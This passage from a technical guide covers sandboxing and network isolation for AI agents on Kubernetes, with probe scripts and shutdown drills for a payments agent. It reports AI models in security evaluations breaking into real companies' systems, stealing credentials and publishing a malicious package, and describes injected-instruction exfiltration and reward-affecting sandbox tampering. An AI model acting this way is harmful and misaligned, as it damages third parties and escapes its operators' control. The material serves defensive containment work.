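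The payments agent waits seconds for its model and runs only a few scripts per incident, so the added overhead of gVisor or Kata is acceptable. This holds for the agent's own pod as well as its sandboxes, and both need the isolation because a compromised library could attack the kernel from the pod or a sandbox.

### Agent Sandbox

In Kubernetes, an operator chooses each pod's type of isolation with a RuntimeClass, a named setting that determines which program runs the pod's containers. The operator must first install gVisor or Kata on the nodes. A sandbox may also need storage, a stable name and a shutdown time, so managing sandboxes this way takes several kinds of Kubernetes record.

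Agent Sandbox combines these in one record called a Sandbox. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced the project as part of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group responsible for running applications. A Sandbox describes a single pod that keeps its name and, if the operator wants, its files across restarts. The project's controller is a program that watches these records and creates, pauses and resumes each pod, and deletes it on schedule.

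Kubernetes' *Overview* describes the project as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to gVisor or Kata. A Sandbox without a RuntimeClass therefore runs with whatever the node uses by default, usually an ordinary container, despite its name. For a payments script, the record could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: payments-diagnostic
  namespace: sandboxes
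spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      hostNetwork: false
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
      - name: script
        image: registry.example/diagnostics:1
        securityContext:
          runAsNonRoot: true
          runAsUser: 1000
          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]
        resources:
          limits:
            cpu: "500m"
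            memory: "512Mi"
```

Three further records speed up this process. A SandboxTemplate holds settings shared by many sandboxes, a SandboxWarmPool keeps some sandboxes running in advance, and a SandboxClaim takes one from the pool. The payments tool server could submit a claim for each script and delete the sandbox afterwards, so that no files pass from one session to the next. Some network plugins take a moment to apply their rules after a pod starts, and a warm pool gives them time to do so before a script arrives.

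According to a Kubernetes blog post, starting a new pod adds about a second, and a warm pool effectively removes this wait. The project's documentation gives few measured start-up times to support this. The limits in Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* are thresholds for passing its load test: one second for at least 90% of claims and five seconds for 99%. By default, the test doesn't set a RuntimeClass, so its results include gVisor's start-up time only if the tester chooses gVisor.

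The same guide gives a pool's refill rate as about 70 to 85 sandboxes per second. If 1,000 agents emptied a pool at once, refilling it would take about 12 to 14 seconds. A large evaluation may need several pools, but the payments agent needs only a few warm sandboxes.

The project released version 0.1.1 in February, and *Agent Sandbox updates* (Kuo, 2026) announced releases up to 0.4.3 on 1 May. By 29 October the project had reached release 1.0.8, the version cited in *Sandman* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for training agents. The records still use a beta version of the interface, `v1beta1`, so operators should check for changes before upgrading. Google's hosted version on GKE is generally available, according to the online guide *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*.

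Support for the two types of isolation was uneven at first. Writing for the Kata project in *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads*, Kaiser (2025) said that its integration worked at launch but had little documentation. The project's example admission policy accepts only gVisor.

### What the sandbox admission policy refuses

Anyone who can create a Sandbox can choose its settings, so the project provides an admission policy that rejects unsafe ones. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* lists its rules:

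| The policy requires | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| The gVisor RuntimeClass | Keep generated code away from the host's kernel |
| No host networking and no ports on the node | Keep the pod on its own network address |
| No access to the host's processes | Stop the pod from seeing or signalling them |
| No service account token, including one mounted by hand | Stop the pod from authenticating to the API server |
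| No folders from the node, and the normal restrictions on `/proc` | Protect the node's files and information about its kernel |
| No privileged mode, extra capabilities or kernel settings | Limit what the pod could do to the host |
| A non-root user | Reduce the harm from a flaw elsewhere |
| Limits on processor time and memory | Stop one sandbox from starving the others |
| On GKE, scheduling rules for gVisor nodes | Put the pod where gVisor is installed |

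The policy checks every container in the pod, including init containers, which run before the main container starts. Otherwise someone could hide a privileged container among them. The project tests the policy with one acceptable sandbox and 17 that each break a rule, and the API server accepted the first and rejected the other 17. These tests don't run any containers, so they don't show whether gVisor contains an attack.

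An operator has to install both the policy and a second record that binds it to the cluster. The documentation describes the policy as a check on Sandbox records, so a caller who can create ordinary pods could avoid it. The payments tool server should therefore have permission to create claims but not pods or templates. The API server also checks a record only when someone creates or changes it, so sandboxes already waiting in a warm pool when the policy is installed may break its rules. Replacing the pool afterward removes them.

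If a user directly creates a Sandbox with bad settings, the API server returns an error. If the settings come from a template, the error appears in the controller's log and the user sees only a claim that never becomes ready, so the failure can be hard to notice. Teams that use Kata have to edit the policy, and teams outside GKE also have to remove its GKE rules.

Forbidding host networking does not reliably block the cloud metadata service, although the documentation says it effectively does. A pod with its own network address can often still reach that service, so the sandbox also needs the egress policy described earlier.

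Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* includes a hardened template that combines gVisor with a network policy that allows only outbound DNS lookups. This is much safer than an open network, but unless the operator also restricts lookups, the policy leaves open the DNS channel that OpenAI's agent used in September.

### Airlock

gVisor and Kata make it harder to reach the node, but the node still enforces the network rules. Airlock, a research design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, removes this dependency. It runs the agent in one virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor, which makes the policy decisions, in another. The processor and its firmware protect both machines' memory from the host as well as from each other. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the agent's entire virtual machine, including its kernel, and the host too.

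The agent's machine has no network card or disk it can use directly. As in OpenShell, the broker intercepts the agent's connection attempts and passes them to the supervisor, but here they travel through memory that only the two machines can access. If the supervisor allows a connection, it opens it through its own machine's network card.

An attacker who takes over the broker can send false requests, but the supervisor checks those as well. The firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host or any other machine, and nobody can change that restriction while the machines are running.

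The agent's files also come from the second machine, which checks each file request. OpenShell normally restricts file access through the agent's kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel can remove the restriction. Airlock's file rules still apply in that case, and they cover every process in the agent's machine.

The second machine also records file and network activity in an append-only ledger outside the computer. It doesn't open a new HTTPS connection until the ledger has stored the record. If an attacker takes over the second machine too, the earlier records survive, but the attacker controls the network rules and the credentials.

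The prototype's costs depend on the type of work:

| Measurement | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between the two machines | Signals that pass through the host | 9.9 microseconds instead of 38.5 |
| Bulk data through a socket | Two processes in one machine | 51–70% less throughput |
| Small writes that must reach the disk | Direct access to the disk | 35% less throughput |
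| Average time for 12 agent tasks | OpenShell in one machine | 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7 |
| The same tasks with the ledger | Airlock without the ledger | 95.0 seconds instead of 91.4 |

The loss of throughput matters less than it might seem, because at least 4.1 gigabits per second remained and the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. The 7% increase in task time is imprecise because agents took different numbers of steps in different runs; the disk-heavy tasks even finished faster with Airlock. Local processing time per step, which rose by 28%, is a better measure of the overhead.

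Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which no commercially available processor supported when Abdollahi and colleagues built the prototype. They used an emulator to check that it worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board on which software imitates the missing hardware, so its speed on real servers is unknown. They base their case for its security on the design and do not report attacks on a working system. The prototype starts sandboxes with Docker, so the payments team could not simply choose it as a RuntimeClass.

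They also suggest moving the second machine's work to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. NVIDIA promotes a similar approach, called Sentry, for its BlueField-4 cards. This would put a network control in the same server as the pod but outside the server's kernel, provided the pod had no other route to the network.

Airlock still relies on the hardware, the firmware and all the software in the second machine. Its guarantees do not cover physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, denial of service or wrong answers from the agent. A malicious host could also work with the agent to pass small amounts of data through timing or emulated devices.

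The guarantees also do not cover misuse of authorised services, the route that OpenAI's agents took in July. If Airlock's policy had allowed access to Artifactory, the supervisor would have forwarded any matching request, including one that exploited a flaw in Artifactory.

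## Testing whether the layers hold, singly and together

A control can be declared in a configuration file, label, contract or prompt without being enforced, meaning that it doesn't block the forbidden action when someone attempts it. Software often accepts such declarations and rarely returns an error, so an operator can only tell whether a control is enforced by attempting the action it forbids.

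### Declared but not enforced

Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, a guide for Azure's managed Kubernetes service, warns that clusters without a policy engine "silently ignore" the NetworkPolicy it creates.

The guide tells operators to use `kubectl get networkpolicy` to confirm that the policy exists. That command lists the policies stored in the API server, so its output is the same on a cluster that doesn't enforce them.

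The policy also allows more traffic than the guide describes. The guide says the agent can call its model provider "and nothing else", and cannot reach the API server. But the egress rules name ports without destinations, which allows traffic to any address on those ports. The agent could send data to any website over HTTPS, and could probably connect to the API server, which usually uses the same port, 443. The metadata service is blocked only because it uses port 80.

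*Sandman* describes a similar gap in an Amazon service that creates sandboxes for training coding agents. Engineers used a label to mark pods that should have no outbound access. In a live check, all six pods with that label reached the internet. The label blocked nothing by itself, and only a modified version of the program that creates pods installed the necessary firewall rules. The program now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules.

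Another live check found that sandboxes with working outbound rules accepted commands from an unrelated pod, because nothing authenticated incoming requests. Testing only outbound traffic would have missed this. The pod could have changed the files in a sandbox used for grading, and thereby changed the reward a model received.

Two init containers now install Sandman's network rules, which the main container cannot change. One set of rules blocks all outgoing traffic except replies and traffic within the pod. The other limits who can connect to the sandbox's command service, which also requires a separate token for each sandbox. In tests that created one sandbox at a time, the median creation time was 2.2 seconds without either set of rules and 3.7 seconds with both. The extra 1.5 seconds would hardly affect the payments agent. Across the 3.1 million sandboxes that Amazon created in two weeks,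 it would add roughly 1,300 hours, spread over thousands of sandboxes running in parallel.

GitLab's remote agent jobs, called flows, can run without a sandbox. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that flows run inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which restricts file and network access. But if the job's image lacks that program, or the job lacks the privileges to start it, the flow by default runs without a sandbox and prints a warning in the job log. The administrator's lists of allowed and blocked domains then have no effect.

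An administrator can now require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox is missing. But the requirement only checks that a command named `srt` exists, and a project that supplies its own image decides what that command does. GitLab acknowledges that the setting cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. It recommends limiting traffic where the jobs run, with a host firewall or a NetworkPolicy.

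### Evaluations with an open route to the internet

In 2026, four AI developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests run with Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and find hidden data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all.

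In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from that company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

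Meta and OpenAI gave similar explanations. *6th August 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. Willison's *5th August 2026* quotes OpenAI's statement that a misconfiguration had connected an environment meant to be isolated.

Google confirmed its case only in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the May incidents at the end of July. Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure, because the model had done no damage. According to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google said it had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

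| Developer | The company's explanation | What its model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the machines with internet access | Entered three organisations' systems |
| Meta | Irregular misconfigured the test | Exploited a vulnerability at another company |
| OpenAI | A misconfiguration connected an isolated test to the internet | Exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name |
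| Google | The model thought the websites were part of the test | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or publicly posted credentials, then stopped |

None of these statements identifies the incorrect setting. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. The companies may therefore have failed to agree on which tests should have internet access. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup with its customers.

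Irregular told Semafor that the case was not a "sandbox escape", which is fair, since the models used a route that was already open. Its claim that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue is more contentious. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objects that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. He is right about the harm, since Anthropic alone described three different scenarios and three victims. But the shared cause matters too, because if Irregular's account is correct, one unverified assumption left four developers' tests exposed.

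The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said that it had internet access. A control that is stated but not in place can therefore do harm when the agent, like its operator, relies on it.

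A script that tried to open one outside connection would have found the open route immediately. Watching the models was a poor way to find it, because at a rate of six incidents in 141,006 runs, a team would have to observe about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Monitoring was also difficult because these models were supposed to carry out attacks. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, among many legitimate attacks that looked just as suspicious. A network log avoids that problem because any outside connection from an environment that should have no internet access deserves an alert, whatever the model was doing.

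### Independent layers

Two layers are independent if the failure of one neither causes the failure of the other nor makes it more likely. As in the earlier example of an in-process check, two independent layers that each fail in 1% of attacks both fail in one attack in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers:

*chance that both fail = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108*

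That is about one attack in 925, nearly eleven times as many. Beyond a certain point, removing a shared cause of failure helps more than strengthening either layer.

To find shared causes of failure, an operator can list what each control depends on, including its kernel, its credentials and the people who can change it. The operator can then look for items that appear on more than one list.

| Controls that look independent | What they may share | Test |
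|---|---|---|
| A container's isolation and its network policy | The node's kernel | Try forbidden destinations from the node itself |
| Two tool servers with separate network rules | A service account | Use one server's token to attempt the other's actions |
| Gateway rules and admission rules | An administrator or a code repository | Check whether one person or one approved change can loosen both |
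| GitLab's sandbox and the setting that requires it | The project's container image | Run a job without the sandbox and see what it can reach |

An operator can test the first pair without exploiting the kernel by running a test pod on the host's network in a staging cluster. The pod stands in for an attacker who has taken over the node. Such an attacker could also make any connection from the pod that the cloud firewall doesn't block.

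A shared administrator is easy to overlook because the two controls may run on different machines. Podala Narasimha suggests keeping the policies for several clouds in one repository. This helps keep them consistent, but one careless approval could weaken both the gateway and the API server. The payments agent can propose changes through pull requests, so it should have no access to that repository. He also wants the platform team to control which cloud permissions a service account receives, so that an agent with write access to its own namespace cannot widen them.

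Two network layers with the same exception are not independent either, as OpenAI's experience with its package service showed.

Adding a layer can also weaken one that already works. Sandman's sandboxes share the node's kernel, which gVisor would help protect. But *Sandman* notes that gVisor only partly supports the packet filter the service uses to guard outbound traffic. A team that added gVisor without repeating its network tests might lose that protection.

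Podala Narasimha's own design may contain such a conflict. It uses Tetragon, a monitoring tool that runs in the node's kernel, to kill any sandbox process that opens a service account token. In a Kata virtual machine, the sandbox's own kernel opens the file, so Tetragon would probably not detect the attempt. gVisor may also hide the file path that Tetragon's rule matches. Each layer could therefore pass its test even if the combination does not work as described.

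### A coverage table for ten threats

Podala Narasimha divides his design into seven technical layers: identity, authorisation and admission, execution isolation, network, tool mediation, data and secrets, and runtime detection. An eighth, governance, covers human approval and limits on how much an agent may do. For each of ten threats, his coverage table marks a layer as a primary control, a supporting control or neither. These are his marks for the network and for the tool gateway, which does the tool mediation:

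| Threat | Network | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions change the agent's goal | Supporting | Primary |
| The agent misuses a legitimate tool | None | Primary |
| The agent uses authority its user lacks | None | Supporting |
| A tool is malicious or has changed | Supporting | Primary |
| Generated code attacks the sandbox | Supporting | None |
| Data or credentials leave the cluster | Primary | Supporting |
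| False content enters the agent's memory | None | Supporting |
| The agent repeats a harmful action | None | Primary |
| One agent impersonates another | Supporting | Primary |
| Nobody can trace an action to a person | None | Primary |

The table lists network policy as the primary control for one threat, the theft of data or credentials, and as a supporting control for four. It lists the gateway as primary for six. These counts understate the network's importance because they leave out its role in forcing tool calls through the gateway. The gateway would do little against those six threats if tool calls could bypass it.

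The full table also shows that one failure would matter most for malicious tools, poisoned memory and impersonation, which each have only one primary layer. For impersonation, the only other layer is the network, which has a supporting role, so an operator who relies on several cooperating agents should test the gateway's authentication first.

Podala Narasimha acknowledges that the marks are his own judgement, not measurements. He reports no attempt by a red team (people who attack a system to test it) to break the design. He proposes adapting AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection, to a cluster. Testers would hide instructions in logs, tickets and tool descriptions. They would then measure how often attacks succeed and how well the agent still works with no controls, with prompt-based defences only, with each layer alone and with all layers together. He had not run these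 ablation tests (experiments that remove parts of a system) when he published the design.

At least one mark would fail such a test. In his list of components, admission control covers tool servers as well as agents, but the policy he prints does not cover tool servers.

### A script that network rules stop

In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, injected text leads the agent to write a script that searches for a service account token and then attacks the kernel. He counters it with four layers. The sandbox contains no token, Tetragon kills a process that tries to open one, gVisor or Kata separates the script from the node's kernel, and the network policy blocks all outbound traffic from the sandbox.

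If someone mounts a token by mistake and Tetragon misses the script, the script can obtain the credential. The network policy alone still prevents the script from sending the token anywhere, using it on the API server, or downloading more attack code.

If the attack on the kernel succeeds, isolation and network policy fail together, and only a firewall outside the node still limits the damage. The payments agent's sandboxes are also allowed to reach one destination, the package mirror, so the scenario works for them only if the mirror has no route out.

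### A loop that network rules cannot stop

Another of his scenarios is the restart loop described earlier, which needs no attacker.

The network policy allows every call, because each one goes from the agent to the gateway. RBAC allows restarts, and so does the admission policy, because they don't change the replica count. Stopping the loop requires counting the agent's actions. The gateway's rate limit slows the restarts, and a budget caps the number of changes to one object. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person after repeated failures on the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that does not improve the problem that triggered it.

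His table lists tool mediation, governance and runtime detection as three separate primary layers for this threat. But in his design the gateway enforces both the rate limits and the budgets, so a broken gateway could disable two of the three. Runtime detection would flag the burst in the API server's audit log, but an alert alone would not stop it. As a backstop, an operator could have that alert automatically withdraw the tool server's permission to make changes.

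Human approval of each production restart would end the loop if the engineer noticed the pattern, but each request would look reasonable by itself.

### Probes from inside the sandbox

Tests should start in the sandbox where the agent's code runs, because neither a configuration review nor a test from an administrator's laptop checks the route that the agent's traffic takes. Aggarwal (2026), in *Introducing the Container Network Insights Agent for AKS*, notes that some of Azure's cluster network layers can fail silently, without the surrounding layers detecting it, so a blocked connection from the sandbox is better evidence that isolation works than a healthy status page.

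*GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces* gives a simple example on Google's service. A script that stands in for untrusted code runs a harmless calculation and then tries to contact the metadata service. The attempt should fail. *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from the vendor Aident, also tests access to a private address that an administrator has set up for the purpose.

Aident's sample can report a block that does not exist. It runs `curl` with the `--fail` option, which treats an HTTP error as a failure. A metadata service that replies with "unauthorised" is clearly reachable, but the script would print `EXPECTED_METADATA_BLOCK`. Testing the connection itself avoids this mistake:

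```python
import socket

def connects(host, port):
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=3).close()
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

def resolves(name):
    try:
        socket.getaddrinfo(name, 443)
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

results = {
    "package mirror":   (connects("10.96.20.5", 8080), True),
    "tool gateway":     (connects("10.96.20.9", 8080), False),
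    "API server":       (connects("10.96.0.1", 443), False),
    "cluster DNS":      (connects("10.96.0.10", 53), False),
    "metadata service": (connects("169.254.169.254", 80), False),
    "outside server":   (connects("203.0.113.10", 443), False),
    "outside name":     (resolves("probe.example.com"), False),
}
failed = [n for n, (got, wanted) in results.items() if got != wanted]
raise SystemExit(", ".join(failed) if failed else 0)
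```

The second value in each pair is the expected result for a payments sandbox, which is allowed to reach only the mirror. The addresses are examples, and the outside server and name should belong to the team. If a proxy intercepts traffic, the script also has to send a request, because the proxy may accept the connection and then refuse the request.

The team should run the same script in an unrestricted pod, where every connection should succeed. Otherwise the team could mistake a server that is down for a working block. *Sandman* describes a comparable check on coding tests: a correct solution has to pass and an empty one has to fail. The engineers rejected two tasks because the empty solution passed.

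The team should also read the logs of the outside server and of the DNS server for the outside name, in case a lookup got out but no answer came back.

The five forbidden connections can take up to 15 seconds to time out, and the name lookup may add more, so the script can run while a sandbox waits in the warm pool. Sandman runs a similar probe inside each grading pod and compares the result with the declared settings. Settings it can't read remain unverified, and a cautious operator would treat them as failures.

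One successful test is not enough, because the environment changes. Irregular found that a name it believed to be fictional matched a real domain, and it now wants to recheck its tests before each run because people register new domains all the time. A cluster also needs retesting after a change to its network plugin, nodes or policies.

### Removing one layer at a time

When a probe fails to connect, it may be unclear which layer stopped it. If one layer blocks everything, the others may have been broken for months. The operator can test the others by switching off that layer in a staging cluster and repeating the attempt.

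| Layer switched off | Attempt | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's rule on replicas | Scale a test deployment to zero | The admission policy |
| The admission policy | Scale a test deployment to zero | The gateway's rule |
| The sandbox's network policy | Connect to the outside server | The cloud firewall |
| Isolation from the node, simulated with host networking | Connect to the outside server | The cloud firewall |

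Seven layers have 128 combinations of on and off, too many for most teams to test. Switching off one layer at a time takes seven tests, and switching off every pair takes another 21. Teams should start with pairs whose layers share a kernel, a credential or an administrator.

Podala Narasimha proposes disabling every layer above an enforcement point, which would show whether that point works alone. Removing a single layer shows whether the system can survive one failure. The operator should record which component refused each attempt. If the admission policy is supposed to be the backstop but the log shows that RBAC refused the attempt, the admission policy has not been tested.

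### Failing closed

Operators should also test what happens when a control can't run. They can stop the policy engine, remove the sandbox runtime from a node or disconnect the egress proxy, then submit ordinary work and check that it stops. Agent Sandbox publishes a sandbox record without the required gVisor setting, and its admission policy should reject this record. Operators can submit it after every upgrade as a quick check that the policy is still active.

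Error handling can hide a control that fails open. Sandman has a pool that limits how many sandboxes exist and how fast they are created. When the pool returned an error, including when it was full, the training program created a sandbox directly, bypassing both limits. This happened in 4.3% of the gradings in one experiment with the pool. Those limits protect capacity rather than security, but a programmer who wants to keep jobs running could easily write the same fallback for a security check.

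Failing closed can also stop legitimate work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June incident in which a configuration change broke flows that ran in the sandbox, because its proxy could not handle the type of connection they needed. Projects with the default setup could not start any flows until GitLab released a fix. During an outage like that, the quickest remedy is to turn the sandbox off. A team should decide beforehand who may do so, for how long, and which other limits must stay in place.

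Strict limits can also change results. Amazon's engineers ran 500 reference solutions to coding tasks under different conditions, and 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound access. The payments team should therefore run its usual diagnostic scripts under the final rules before an incident, while there is time to add a missing package.

### Rehearsing the shutdown

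Podala Narasimha wants a single, rehearsed action that disables an agent by revoking its service account and cloud identity, ending its gateway sessions, applying a quarantine network policy and scaling it to zero. He argues that revoking the agent's identity is enough even if the pod keeps running, because every permitted route requires that identity.

That is true only if every route requires the identity. A script in a sandbox may not need one to contact the package mirror, and cloud credentials that the agent received earlier may work until they expire. The operator should therefore revoke the identity and cut network access at the same time, and include the sandboxes in both steps.

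For the payments agent, a drill could run in this order:

1. Start a test agent with an open connection, a running sandbox and a tool call awaiting approval.
2. Cut the network for the agent and its sandboxes, using deny rules or by removing the policies that allow traffic.
3. Revoke the agent's Kubernetes and cloud identities, end its gateway sessions and cancel pending approvals.
4. Stop the tool server from creating sandboxes for that agent.
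5. Run the probes again from inside the pods, and try the old credentials from another machine.
6. Copy the logs and files that investigators would need, then delete the pods.

The open connection shows whether the network plugin cuts existing connections too. Deleting the pods last preserves evidence that scaling to zero would destroy.

Stopping new sandboxes needs a separate step because Kubernetes may finish a request after the program that made it has exited. In a stress test of Sandman, 5,904 pods remained until a final clean-up removed them. At the peak, there were at least 4,181 more running pods than agents to use them. An operator who stops only the agent could leave its sandboxes running.

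The drill should measure the time from the decision to the last successful probe. A rehearsal might have revealed the fault in the automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September.
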